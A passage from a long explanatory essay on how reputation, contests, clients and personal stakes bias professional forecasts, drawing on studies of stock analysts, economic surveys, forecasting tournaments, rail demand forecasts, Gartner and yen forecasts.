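Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest model adds private evidence. Its forecasters also share a prior, so more of them are right when the outcome is near the prior than when it is far away. The car forecaster's honest forecast is 40%. Moving slightly above 40% barely reduces the chance of being right, because the forecaster thinks outcomes just above 40% are almost as likely as 40% itself. But it noticeably reduces the number of rivals who would share the prize. If the rivals are all honest, the best forecast is 60%, which ignores the public information entirely.

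If the rivals exaggerate too, the area near the prior is less crowded and there is less to gain by leaving it. The process settles at a weight C on private evidence that satisfies

C² = (1 − C) × (precision of private evidence ÷ precision of prior),

where precision is one divided by the variance. When the two are equally precise, C is about 0.62 and the forecast is 44.7%. The table shows the results for the same prior of 20% and private evidence of 60% when that evidence deserves more or less weight.

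| Weight the private evidence deserves | Honest forecast | Reputation model, trusting audience | Contest model, everyone competing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.0 | 20.4 | 31.3 |
| 50% | 40.0 | 30.0 | 44.7 |
| 90% | 56.0 | 52.4 | 56.3 |

Forecasters in contests exaggerate most when they know little that the public does not. In the top row, the forecaster moves 11.3 points from the prior when the evidence justifies only 4. If private evidence deserves less than about 38% of the weight and the rivals are honest, a single strategic forecaster has no best forecast, because a more extreme one is always better.

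A reader who knows the prior and the weight C can undo contest exaggeration, for example by calculating from a forecast of 44.7% that the private evidence pointed to 60%. But once an audience allows for reputational shading, forecasters stop revealing their exact evidence, and no reader can recover it.

### How to tell caution from exaggeration in data

Forecasts usually vary less from year to year than outcomes do, even when forecasters are honest, because they cannot foresee every surprise. Newspapers often mistake this for proof of herding, where forecasters follow the crowd. Forecasts may also cluster together only because forecasters have little private information.

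A better test is to check the direction of forecasters' errors when they depart from public expectations. Suppose investors expect a company to earn $1.00 a share and an analyst forecasts $1.10. If analysts forecast honestly, actual earnings in many such cases should average $1.10. An average of $1.15 would mean that analysts hold back part of what they know, while an average of $1.05 would mean that they exaggerate.

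Ottaviani and Sørensen report that the studies with the best controls for public information find strong exaggeration in stock analysts' earnings forecasts, which fits the contest model. Earlier researchers had doubted such findings because forecasters make many of the same mistakes. For example, a surprise recession makes everyone wrong in the same direction, so a hundred forecasts of one year's growth provide much less evidence than a hundred independent tests would. Ottaviani and Sørensen say the later studies dealt with this problem.

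### Young analysts and dismissal

The best-known evidence that career concerns push forecasters toward the consensus comes from stock analysts. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate earnings forecasts. Among equally accurate analysts, the inexperienced were also more likely to lose their jobs over forecasts that departed from the consensus.

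Young analysts behaved as if they knew this. They stayed closer to the consensus, published later, and revised their forecasts more often. If standing alone is dangerous, one would expect people to wait for others' forecasts and then adjust their own.

The behaviour could also arise because inexperienced analysts probably have less private information. Their honest forecasts would then be closer to the consensus, and they might publish late to learn from better-informed colleagues. The dismissals are harder to explain this way, although employers may have taken a bold forecast as a sign of poor judgment that the accuracy measure had missed.

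These findings are compatible with the evidence that stock analysts exaggerate overall. Hong and colleagues compared young analysts with older ones, and the young could deviate less than the old even if both groups deviated more than their information justified. The two results suggest that competition for attention is the stronger influence on established analysts and that fear of dismissal weakens its effect on beginners.

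The evidence is less clear on whether forecasters in general grow bolder with age. Owen Lamont found that they did in *Business Week*'s annual survey of economists. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, looked for the same pattern but did not find it in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey, which prints each economist's name and employer beside the forecasts.

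### Forecasters who live on publicity

If the contest model is right, the forecasters who gain most from publicity should stray furthest from the consensus. Laster and colleagues tested this with 1,197 forecasts of the next year's US economic growth from *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a newsletter that collects professional forecasts. The forecasts came from 129 firms between 1976 and 1995.

Winners of such surveys get free advertising. *Blue Chip* honours the most accurate forecaster at an annual dinner, and *Business Week* used to print the winner's photograph. When Laurence Meyer was being considered for a seat on the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in 1996, newspapers mentioned that his firm had twice produced *Blue Chip*'s top forecast. Reporters have little reason to name the worst forecaster, since an embarrassed firm might stop taking part.

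Before looking at the results, Laster and colleagues reasoned that manufacturers would care most about accuracy, because they use forecasts mainly for their own planning. Independent consultants would care most about attention, because their business depends on being well known, and banks and securities firms would fall in between. The forecasts fitted this order. Those from manufacturers and other industrial companies differed from the consensus by an average of 0.37 percentage points, and those from independent forecasters by 0.82.

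The direction of the deviations did not depend on the type of employer, so there was no sign that firms leaned toward the growth rate that would suit them. Deviating also reduced accuracy. Over the whole period, the consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms that had forecast for at least twelve years. Four firms beat it in the first half and ten in the second, but none did both times. A firm that wanted only accuracy could have copied the previous month's consensus.

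The evidence suggests that the pursuit of publicity affects forecasts, but it does not rule out other causes. The type of employer explained about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts strayed from the consensus. Independent forecasters also made the largest errors, which could mean that they traded accuracy for attention or that they knew less. Confident people may also be more likely to start their own firms, which would produce the same pattern. The economists Ehrbeck and Waldmann found similar deviations in interest rate forecasts and thought sincere overconfidence was the most likely cause.

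Laster and colleagues also raise the "Rolodex hypothesis", named after the rotating card files in which journalists kept their contacts. A forecaster who always predicts a crash may get calls from reporters whether or not the crashes happen. If this is correct, a forecaster can benefit without ever being right, whereas in the contest model the forecaster has to be right occasionally.

Mitchell and Pearce found the same pattern in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey from 1982 to 2002, where independent forecasters made more extreme forecasts of interest rates and the dollar–yen exchange rate than economists at financial institutions did. Most of the survey's forecasters were less accurate than someone who always predicted no change, so their departures from the consensus did not reflect much private knowledge. Because the pattern appears in two surveys covering different variables, it is unlikely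 to be an accident of one newsletter. But the surveys cannot show whether it comes from incentives or from the kind of person who becomes an independent forecaster.

### Whether surveys show what forecasters believe

Economists often use surveys of professional forecasters as a direct measure of expectations. In *Biased Surveys*, Gemmi and Valchev (2023) tested whether the answers are honest by examining how forecasters use public information. They used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which about 40 people answer each quarter for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia.

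Each respondent can see the previous quarter's average forecast, which is very accurate. Respondents who wanted only accuracy would make full use of it, so the gap between it and their own earlier forecasts would not predict the errors in their new ones. Gemmi and Valchev found that the gap did predict the errors for all 15 economic variables they studied. Suppose two forecasters revised their growth forecasts by the same amount, but last quarter's average was one point further above the first one's old forecast than above the second's. Actual growth then exceeded the first one's new forecast by about 0.57 points more than it exceeded the second's. The forecasters had not moved far enough toward the average.

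They also reacted too strongly to everything else. For a given distance from last quarter's average, each extra point of upward revision to a growth forecast went with an outcome about 0.34 points lower relative to that forecast. The contest model implies that forecasters will give too little weight to shared information and too much to their own, as they did here. The simpler theory that people overreact to all news does not explain why they gave shared information too little weight.

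Overconfidence in one's own information could produce the same pattern, so Gemmi and Valchev added two tests. First, they examined the Federal Reserve's internal staff forecasts, which stay secret for five years and earn nobody publicity. Eight of the eleven series showed no clear bias. The exceptions were consumer price inflation and two measures of government spending. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because it involves a single forecasting team and the estimates are imprecise. For growth, the estimated neglect of last quarter's average was 0.22, with a margin of error that included zero, against 0.57 in the survey. The Fed's staff may also be better forecasters.

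Second, Gemmi and Valchev compared two kinds of public information and found that forecasters neglected the previous average forecast more than the latest official figures. This result is the better evidence of a strategic motive, because forecasters who wanted to stand out would especially avoid the others' average. If they merely overrated their own information, they would have no obvious reason to treat the two differently.

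The Philadelphia survey does not publish respondents' names beside their forecasts, but many respondents also take part in surveys that do. Gemmi and Valchev found that these forecasters tend to submit the same number to both, which is easier than preparing two forecasts. When they do, any distortion in the forecast published under their names carries over to the anonymous survey.

Gemmi and Valchev used a model of these incentives to estimate what respondents really believed. They concluded that respondents disagree 20–80% less than their published forecasts suggest, and that exaggeration makes the consensus 30–100% more precise than an average of honest beliefs would be. These figures depend on the model being right.

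The car example shows how the second result can happen. Suppose the truth is 60% and the prior is 20%. Many forecasters have private evidence scattered around 60%, and each should weight that evidence and the prior equally. Their honest forecasts average 40% because they all give weight to the same misleading prior. If they exaggerate as in the contest model, the average rises to 44.7%, because their individual errors cancel out and the group relies less on the prior. If they shade toward the prior to look well informed, the average is only 30%. So contest incentives make each published forecast a worse guide to that forecaster's belief but improve the average.

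### Leaderboards and prizes for volunteers

Volunteer forecasters rarely risk their jobs, but they often compete in contests. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which a perfect forecaster, who knows the true probability distribution for each question, competes against 30 weaker rivals for one of three prizes. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly and 17.3% of the time when distorting the forecasts on two questions. With more than about ten questions, distorting any one of them helped much less.

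In another simulation, forecasters competed on ten yes-or-no questions. Skilled forecasters who took the question closest to 50% and randomly moved their answer to 0% or 100% were the most likely to reach the top five. Unskilled forecasters were the next most likely. Skilled forecasters who answered honestly were the least likely, because their scores were too similar and varied too little for luck to lift any of them into the top five. Sempere and Lawsen chose the mix of competitors, and a different mix might change the ranking, but the simulation shows that a leaderboard can differ greatly from a ranking by skill.

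Other rules reward copying the crowd. Points on Metaculus grew with the number of questions answered. One of the two researchers, who ranked in the site's top 50, thought that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by entering the crowd's median on every question. At least one person in the top ten scored worse per question than the crowd's forecast. On sites that add up each person's lead over the others, copying the average forecast is always at least as good as skipping the question, because that forecast never scores worse than the forecasters' average score. When people copy the crowd and never return to update, their old forecasts make the average slow to respond to news.

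The time a question takes to resolve can also distort forecasts. CSET-Foretell, a forecasting site run by a Georgetown University research centre, asked whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook over the following four years. A forecaster in the site's top 1% explained that a high forecast would earn many points soon if the answer was "yes". A "no" could come only after four years, when the forecaster would probably no longer care about the score. It was therefore better to give a high probability, whatever the forecaster believed.

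The improper scoring rule at Good Judgment Open had a similar effect on questions that could end early. The site averaged a person's daily scores over the time the question stayed open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in the next two weeks and otherwise will not happen all year. If it happens, the question closes and the first two weeks make up the entire score. If it doesn't, those two weeks count for only 2/52 of the score. A forecaster who says p for two weeks and 0% afterwards expects a penalty of

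0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²,

which is smallest at p = 74%. The forecaster believes 10% and does best by saying 74%. Counting each day's forecast as a fixed share of the full year would repair this, at the price of making questions that end early worth less.

Sempere and Lawsen cite a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, on which the crowd's early forecasts were too high, as this rule would encourage. They doubt that anyone was deliberately gaming the system, but people can learn from their scores that high early forecasts do better, without noticing why.

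Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had raised the problem with IARPA during the agency's forecasting tournament. The other participants had voted to keep the rule, but the platform that superforecasters now use has a proper scoring rule. The flaw may account for part of the benefit that the Good Judgment Project found in pushing pooled forecasts toward 0% or 100%, though Sempere and Lawsen think the effect was small.

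Prizes also discourage people from sharing what they know. Participants in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, with $50,000 in prizes, commented so little at first that the organisers required each of them to post at least three comments in later rounds. One of the site's ten highest-ranked forecasters admitted to commenting less since realising that it was better not to share. Among those ten, the median forecaster had commented on about 9% of the questions they answered. That figure alone doesn't prove that prizes discourage sharing, since some people don't enjoy writing comments, and nobody measured the same forecasters in tournaments without prizes.

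### A contest that rewards honesty

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can give everyone a strict reason to be honest if its rules pick the winner without any element of chance. Their solution is a lottery. Each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of winning, which then rises or falls according to how their score compares with the others' average:

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

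The score is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better.

In the earlier example, two forecasters put an event at 80% and 90%, and the first gained by saying 95% when the best score won. Under the lottery, if both report honestly and the event happens, their scores are 0.96 and 0.99, and the first wins with probability 48.5%. If it doesn't happen, the first wins with probability 58.5%. By the first forecaster's own estimate, the overall chance of winning is 50.5% with an honest report and 49.4% with a report of 95%.

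The drawback is that luck mostly decides who wins. A forecaster's chance of winning is at most 2/n, so in a field of 100 even a perfect forecaster wins no more than 2% of the time. Because the best forecaster wins so rarely, the prize gives people little reason to work hard. Witkowski and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, no honest contest can do better for one event and two forecasters.

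With many questions, the organisers can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the chance that the best forecaster wins the prize approaches 100%, but slowly. Suppose one of two forecasters has a Brier score 0.02 better than the other's, which is close to the gap between the pooled forecasts of superforecasters and ordinary volunteers. The better forecaster wins each lottery 51% of the time, so it would take nearly 7,000 questions to give them a 95% chance of winning the prize.

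The questions must also be independent of one another, and so must the forecasters' beliefs about them. Questions about one technology are seldom independent. A hundred questions that all depend on whether batteries get cheaper are closer to one question. The organisers of a small tournament on a new technology therefore have to choose between a contest that identifies good forecasters and one that gives them an incentive to report honestly.

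Paying everyone according to their own score would avoid the choice, but it lacks the appeal of a big prize and requires many small payments. Sempere and Lawsen suggest also rewarding forecasters for the group's accuracy, so that they benefit from sharing information. Sponsors dislike this because the organisers then can't fix the total prize money in advance.

### Which pressure wins, and what it does to forecasts of rare change

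Most forecasters face both pressures. In the model of Marinovic and colleagues, each forecaster wants both to appear well informed and to win, and the stronger motive determines which way the forecast leans. Forecasts are honest only if the two motives balance exactly.

Forecasters are likely to be more cautious when one employer or client judges each forecast, when a single visible mistake can end a career, and when they are still unsure of their own ability. Junior analysts work under these conditions, and perhaps so did the underconfident Canadian intelligence analysts, who had to defend their judgments to managers. Forecasters are likely to exaggerate more when many people forecast the same thing, only the winners appear in the press or on a leaderboard, and losing does them little harm. Independent economists and volunteers competing for a few prizes are in this position.

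Forecasts of rare technological change have both problems, because the public expects continuity and any one person's evidence to the contrary is usually weak. The top row of the table therefore applies. Private evidence that deserves a 10% weight should move the forecast by 4 points, from 20% to 24%, but a cautious forecaster moves it by 0.4 points.

If a thousand forecasters each have weak, independent evidence that the true figure is 60%, pooling that evidence would reveal it. But the average of their cautious forecasts is 20.4%, and it would be only 24% if they all reported honestly. Agreement among many cautious experts that little will change is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, because each may be withholding a small piece of evidence that much will change.

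Contests for publicity can lead some forecasters to predict events they think unlikely. Suppose that 100 forecasters all believe there is a 2% chance of a breakthrough this year, and that only publicity matters to them. In Laster and colleagues' model, two of them predict the breakthrough and 98 predict that it won't happen, so the average forecast is still 2%. But the model assumes that a correct forecast earns the same publicity whichever outcome occurs, and correctly predicting a breakthrough is surely more newsworthy than correctly predicting an uneventful year. If it earns ten times the publicity, 17 forecasters predict the breakthrough, and the average forecast rises to 17% although everyone still believes 2%.

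If the breakthrough happens, reporters will find 17 people who predicted it. Those correct predictions are almost no evidence of skill, since all 100 forecasters held the same belief. A forecaster who knew more would also have been right on other questions and about the many years when nothing happened.

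## Forecasts paid for by clients: stock analysts and consultants

Reputation can distort a forecast even when nobody has a stake in the outcome. Stock analysts and consultants often face a more direct pressure, because whoever pays for the forecast gains from a particular number. A company selling new shares wants investors to expect high earnings, and it pays the analyst's bank to sell the shares. A city applying for a rail grant wants a forecast of high ridership, and it pays the planners who make the forecast.

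In the first section's formula, an outside reward of b per unit raises the forecaster's best report by b/2, or by b/(2k) if the penalty for error counts k times as heavily. A paying client raises b. Delay lowers k, because the client may have received its money and the forecaster may have changed jobs before anyone can check the number. An analyst's earnings forecast can be checked within a year or so, while a rail forecast may not be checked for a decade.

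Clients can also get a high number from honest forecasters, by publishing only the highest of several sincere estimates.

### What advances an analyst's career

Researchers can rarely see what banks pay individual analysts, so Hong and Kubik (2003) tracked job moves instead. *Analyzing the Analysts* covers about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerage firms between 1983 and 2000. It counts a move into the year's ten most prestigious firms, where pay could exceed $15 million, as a promotion and a move out of that group as a demotion.

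Hong and Kubik ranked the analysts covering each company by the size of their errors and noted whose forecasts were above the average of the others' forecasts. They averaged these measures over three years and controlled for experience, employer and the companies covered. The table applies their estimated effects to the average rates for analysts with at least three years' experience. The figures for optimists compare analysts of equal accuracy.

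| Analyst's record | Yearly chance of demotion from the top tier | Yearly chance of promotion to it |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 8% | 3% |
| Least accurate tenth | 13% | 1% |
| Most optimistic tenth | 5% | 5% |

Stock analysts are rewarded for accuracy, contrary to what some regulators and economists had argued, but they are also rewarded for optimism. The most optimistic analysts were about 90% more likely to be promoted, but promotions were so rare that this meant only two or three extra promotions a year per hundred analysts. The most pessimistic tenth did not fare measurably worse than the rest.

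Hong and Kubik point out that employers may be promoting analysts for persuasiveness rather than optimism, because an analyst has to support a high forecast with a convincing report. It is also unclear whether the optimists believed their numbers. A bank that hires sincere optimists gets high forecasts without asking anyone to inflate them. Either way, the analysts at the most prominent banks would lean optimistic.

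The incentives looked stronger where the bank had more to gain. Some analysts covered companies whose first share sale their own bank had recently managed, or underwritten. Being among the least accurate raised an analyst's yearly chance of demotion by about six percentage points if they covered no such companies, but by only about four points if such companies made up 5% of their list. Optimism also gave analysts more protection if they covered such companies. Both differences were significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard.

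The late-1990s boom in internet stocks had a similar effect. Before 1996, poor accuracy raised the yearly chance of demotion by about eight percentage points, but from 1996 to 2000 it raised it by less than five. In the formula, a fall of that size in k would increase the best exaggeration by about three quarters, even if the reward for optimism stayed the same. Hong and Kubik also estimated that optimism gave more protection during the boom, but that change could easily be due to chance.

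### What the 2003 settlement changed

In April 2003 ten large Wall Street firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle cases brought by federal and state regulators, and two more firms later settled on similar terms. Regulators alleged that investment bankers had helped to evaluate analysts, influenced their pay, and implicitly promised favourable research to potential clients, according to GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a review by the audit office of the US Congress. The firms neither admitted nor denied the charges.

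The settlement tried to remove the reward for optimism. According to the US securities regulator's announcement, *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (SEC, 2003), firms had to separate research from banking, stop tying analysts' pay to banking revenue, and keep analysts out of pitches for banking business. They also had to publish their analysts' past ratings and price targets so that investors could compare records.

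Recommendations did become less optimistic. According to a study cited by GAO, analysts at one point issued 35 "buy" recommendations for every "sell", but only three by June 2003. But most of that drop came before the settlement took effect, while share prices were collapsing and new industry-wide rules were coming in.

A comparison between banks gives better evidence, because the crash and the industry rules affected all of them. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, by Shane Corwin, Larocque and Michael Stegemoller (summarised in Larocque, 2017), compared the 12 banks in the settlement with other banks from 1998 to 2009. It measured how much more favourably analysts rated their own bank's clients than other analysts did. This favouritism fell by as much as 81% at the 12 banks and had disappeared by 2009, but it remained strong at the other banks.

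At the 12 banks, only analysts hired before the settlement still showed favouritism after 2003. Larocque takes this as a sign that hiring, training or culture had changed. Punishment may also have mattered more than the rules about pay, since the 12 banks had paid fines and faced scrutiny that the others did not.

Less favouritism did not clearly make earnings forecasts more accurate; the studies GAO reviewed had mixed results. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues found in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (2009) that optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative, but that recommendations as a whole became less informative. Many firms had switched from five grades to three, which leaves less room for distinctions. Analysts also remained reluctant to be negative about their own bank's clients.

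In December 2025 the SEC agreed to end the settlement's remaining restrictions, and a court approved the change. Cook, the head of FINRA, defends the decision in *Time to Move On*. FINRA is the industry body whose rules now do the same job. They still ban basing analysts' pay on banking business, and they cover more than 250 firms outside the settlement. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected to dropping the requirement for a chaperone whenever bankers and analysts talk. Larocque's results give his concern some support, since earlier industry-wide rules did little at banks outside the settlement. But FINRA adopted its current, broader rules in 2015, after Larocque's data end.

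### Forecasting for a possible next employer

The settlement did not address analysts' own career plans. Analysts who cover banks forecast some companies that could hire them. Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2017), in *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, studied 228 analysts who covered both potential employers (banks with research departments) and companies without a research department. Comparing each analyst's forecasts for the two groups controls for temperament, since a natural optimist should be optimistic about both.

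Measured against the typical error of analysts at top firms, the analysts' first forecast of the year was about 9% more optimistic for banks that might hire them than for the other companies, and their last forecast was about 23% more pessimistic. An analyst who wants to please a company starts high and ends low, because the company looks good when investors expect a strong year and it then beats the final forecast. The differences were small, about four cents on a dollar even in a test that matched similar companies and found a much larger gap for the last forecast.

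Among 468 analysts who changed firms, those whose last forecasts of the year about possible employers were too low were more likely to move to a more prestigious firm. Overly optimistic forecasts early in the year made no difference.

The pattern became stronger after 2003. Horton and colleagues suggest that the settlement cut banks' research budgets and therefore analyst jobs, which gave analysts more reason to court employers. They got the same result after leaving out companies that had lost analysts, so reduced coverage is probably not the explanation. But several of the estimates are only weakly significant. On one of the two measures of bias, the last forecasts for possible employers were more optimistic in the raw averages, and the pessimism appeared only after adjusting for other differences.

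The size and sign of b depend on what the paying party, or the future employer, wants at the time. A reader who assumes that forecasters with a stake always overstate would therefore correct the last forecasts in the wrong direction.

### Rail and road traffic

The largest errors come from forecasts that nobody can check for years. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2005) compares actual first-year traffic with the forecast available when the government decided to build, for 27 rail and 183 road projects in 14 countries. The paper covers planners and promoters in general and does not separate consultants from public employees.

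| | Rail | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Average actual traffic compared with forecast | 51% lower | 9.5% higher |
| Projects off by more than 20% | 84% | 50% |
| Projects off by more than 40% | 72% | 25% |

A shortfall of 51% means that planners typically forecast about twice as many passengers as the lines carried. The rail column leaves out two German lines that carried far more passengers than forecast. Including them reduces the average shortfall to 39.5%. Road forecasts were often badly wrong too, but they were too low about as often as too high. Neither kind of forecast became more accurate over 30 years.

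Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that the rail forecasts were inflated deliberately rather than by mistake. Rail promoters compete harder for government money than road promoters do, so they have more reason to inflate their forecasts. Honest forecasters should also have noticed, over three decades, that their numbers kept coming out too high.

The researchers also collected explanations for the errors in 234 projects. Deliberate slanting was the second most common explanation for rail but not a leading one for road. However, they got explanations directly from project managers for only 16 projects. Explanations for the other 218 came from earlier studies, some by scholars who had already argued that rail promoters deceive the public. It is not always clear from the data whether a manager or a researcher gave the explanation.

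Honest mistakes can also be large, one-sided and slow to disappear. Danish road forecasts became far too low in the 1980s. Forecasters had fitted their models to the years after the 1973 and 1979 oil crises, when traffic fell, and assumed traffic would stay weak. Their typical error grew from 3% to 55% in about a decade, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute to outdated assumptions, not deceit.

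People are too optimistic about their own projects even when no client is paying for a favorable forecast. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, whose members privately estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert in curriculum design, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and took another eight years.

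Selection may also explain part of the rail errors. Suppose two cities each propose a line that would carry 100 passengers an hour. Their forecasters are honest but imprecise, and each is equally likely to say 50 or 150. If the government funds the line with the higher forecast, the average forecast for the line it builds is 125, because there is a three in four chance that at least one forecast is 150. Built lines will therefore carry fewer passengers than forecast on average, even though neither forecaster was biased. The average shortfall grows with the number of proposals per grant, so tougher competition for rail money would increase this effect as well as deliberate inflation.

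Selection alone probably does not explain why forecasts were double the real traffic in most projects, unless honest forecasts vary enormously. The evidence supports a large role for incentives in rail, but it is not enough to determine how much of the error was deliberate. Measuring that would require comparing forecasts of the same line from planners with and without a stake in building it.

### Gartner and the metaverse

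Technology consultancies sell to both buyers and makers of technology, and makers gain from forecasts of fast growth. The consultancies' forecasts may also change what happens. Neil Pollock and Robin Williams studied Gartner from the inside for *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future* (2016). According to Christopher May's review for the London School of Economics, they reject the view that Gartner's knowledge is superficial, and argue that its predictions influence which technologies organisations adopt and can become almost self-fulfilling if the firm promotes them widely enough.

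If forecasts influence adoption, a good record is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. Suppose 20% of companies would adopt a product without any forecast, and each percentage point in the forecast persuades another 0.5% of companies to adopt. A forecast of 40% then comes true, because it adds 20 points to the original 20. A forecast of 60% produces 50% adoption and misses by only 10 points. Each point of overstatement adds only half a point of error. If the penalty for error grows with its square, the forecaster's best exaggeration, for a given reward per point, is therefore four times as large as it would be if the forecast had no effect.

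One of Gartner's forecasts shows that influence has limits. In February 2022, a few months after Facebook renamed itself Meta, Gartner predicted that by 2026 a quarter of people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse for work, shopping, education, social life or entertainment. It defined the metaverse loosely, as a lasting shared virtual space that people could enter from any device, including a tablet.

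A quarter of the world's population is about two billion people. Roblox, one of the largest online platforms that resembles the definition, reported about 150 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025. Even if all of them counted, Gartner's forecast would need more than thirteen times as many. Counting most online games would bring the total closer, but those games were already popular in 2022, so Gartner would then have predicted little that was new.

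Gartner gave no probability, but if it meant that the outcome was more likely than not, its Brier score is at least 0.25. The error fits the theory that consultants inflate forecasts for markets their clients want to enter. But a single miss chosen after the fact is weak evidence, as are the critics' lists of failed mobile phone forecasts, which were also chosen after the fact.

Consultants also forecast too low. Tech Monitor notes that in early 2009 Gartner expected the sharpest fall in PC sales in history, but later that year it reported the strongest growth in seven years. Forrester expected advertising spending to stay flat in 2018, but it grew by 6.3% in Britain. Both firms had clients who would have preferred higher forecasts.

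### Analysts' estimates of AI spending

The most important recent error also went the other way. Stock analysts underestimated capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and other large technology companies, which have been building data centres for AI. Goldman Sachs's *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (December 2025) found that at the start of both 2024 and 2025, the analysts' consensus forecast implied growth of about 20% over the year, but spending grew by more than 50% each time. In February 2026 Amazon announced plans to spend about $200 billion that year, when analysts had expected less than $150 billion. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as warehouses, but AI drove most of the growth.

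If payment simply made forecasts optimistic, the estimates of capital spending should have been too high. But capital spending is a cost that often worries investors, so an analyst who wants to flatter Amazon has a reason to forecast less of it. This makes the theory that payment distorts forecasts harder to test, because a motive can then explain an error in either direction.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in these data centres, provides a cleaner test. Its sales are its customers' spending, so a high forecast flatters it. Analysts' forecasts were too low there as well. In May 2023 the company told investors to expect sales of about $11 billion in the next quarter, more than 50% above the roughly $7 billion analysts had forecast. Companies like to beat final forecasts, as Horton and colleagues found, but a far smaller gap would have been enough for that.

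Caution explains the misses better. Growth of 50% a year is unusual for companies this large, and each analyst had only weak evidence that it would happen. Analysts also rely on what company managers tell them, and the managers repeatedly raised their own spending plans. Most people who forecast an abrupt change probably looked at the same history and made the same mistake, whether or not anyone paid them.

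Discounting the paid forecasts would have increased the error. Suppose companies spent 100 in one year, analysts forecast 120 for the next, and the companies then spent 150. A reader who suspected hype and halved the predicted growth would have expected 110 and missed by 40 instead of 30. To correct a forecast, a reader needs a record of errors on similar questions as well as knowledge of the forecaster's motive.

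### Whether clients are buying forecasts at all

Consultants could object to being judged on calibration, since few of their clients ask for calibrated probabilities. Clients want a description of the market, a common vocabulary and an argument for a decision. Technology executives interviewed by Tech Monitor broadly agree. One, a long-standing Gartner subscriber, used predictions as background on large trends but never found them specific enough to plan with. Another, who placed little weight on analysts' reports, said a prediction might occasionally strengthen the case for a project.

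Professional investors also seem to allow for analysts' conflicts of interest. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, found that banking conflicts made recommendations more optimistic, especially in the late-1990s boom, but that share prices and trading volumes responded as if investors recognised the conflicts and discounted the advice. A conflicted analyst may also know more. *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"* found that the stocks analysts named as their best ideas came from their bank's clients more often than ordinary "buy" recommendations did, yet were also better investments.

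A poor Brier score doesn't prove that a consultant served the client badly. A client who wanted support for a project may be satisfied with a forecast that turns out to be wrong. But the same number then reaches people who didn't order it and who treat it as a prediction. GAO cites a study that found signs that biased stock recommendations moved wealth from individual investors, who took them at face value, to institutions, which didn't.

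Engineers also have to build from the forecast. Planners of Bangkok's $2 billion Skytrain forecast 2.5 times as many passengers as the trains later carried, so the builders made the platforms too long for the shortened trains that now run and bought cars that sit idle in the depot.

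## Holding a position: traders, investors and employees with a stake

A consultant gains from a favourable forecast by pleasing a client. Investors and employees gain or lose through a position of their own, meaning a financial or career stake whose value depends on the outcome or on what others believe about it.

Holding a position can change what people say. Suppose a trader who thinks a drug has a 30% chance of regulatory approval pays 30 cents for a contract that will pay $1 if it is approved. By that estimate, the contract is worth only what it cost. But if the trader persuades others that the chance is 50%, the price rises to about 50 cents, and the trader can sell at a profit whatever the regulator decides. The trader may also come to sincerely believe the 50% after buying, which would be motivated belief rather than shading.

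Traders' private behaviour helps to show whether they believe what they say in public. A trader who doesn't believe the story sells while urging others to buy, and one who believes it buys more. But buying more does not show that the position caused the belief, because someone who thought the chance was 50% all along would also have bought at 30 cents. Testing that requires either a comparison with similar people who have no stake or stakes assigned at random.

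### Currency forecasts that suit the employer

Japanese exporters profit from a weak yen and importers from a strong one. Ito (1988), in *Foreign Exchange Rate Expectations*, used this to test whether forecasters lean toward what helps their employers. Twice a month, a Tokyo research centre telephoned currency experts at the same 44 companies and asked where the yen would stand against the dollar in one, three and six months. The companies included 15 banks and brokers, nine exporters and five importers. Ito used 51 rounds of answers, covering about two years from 1985.

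To isolate each company's consistent bias, Ito subtracted the average forecast on each date from the company's own forecast, which removes the effect of public news that all the companies were using. About half of the 44 companies had a statistically significant bias. Exporters expected a weaker yen than the others did at every horizon. One month ahead, they expected the yen to rise by 0.8%, while importers expected 1.9% and trading companies 2.0%. Exporters' forecasts differed by a constant amount, and exporters did not respond differently to recent movements in the exchange rate. The published version, Ito (1990), calls the pattern "wishful expectations".

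The yen rose by 2.1% in an average month, so the importers looked like the better forecasters, but they may have predicted a rise because they wanted one. All the groups underestimated the rise, by much more than their forecasts differed from each other. Over three months the yen rose by 6% on average, while the typical forecast was 1.4%.

Ito doubted that the exporters were trying to manipulate the market through the average forecast, which the centre gave to the press. Each company counted for one forty-fourth of the average, so even the one-month forecaster who leaned furthest toward a weak yen, by about 3%, moved it by only 0.07 percentage points. The centre also kept the companies' identities secret. The exporters may instead have set a slightly optimistic exchange rate for internal accounts, to encourage their sales staff, and that rate may have influenced their answers. Ito thought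 the respondents might simply be naive, but the survey can't prove this because it recorded only what they said.

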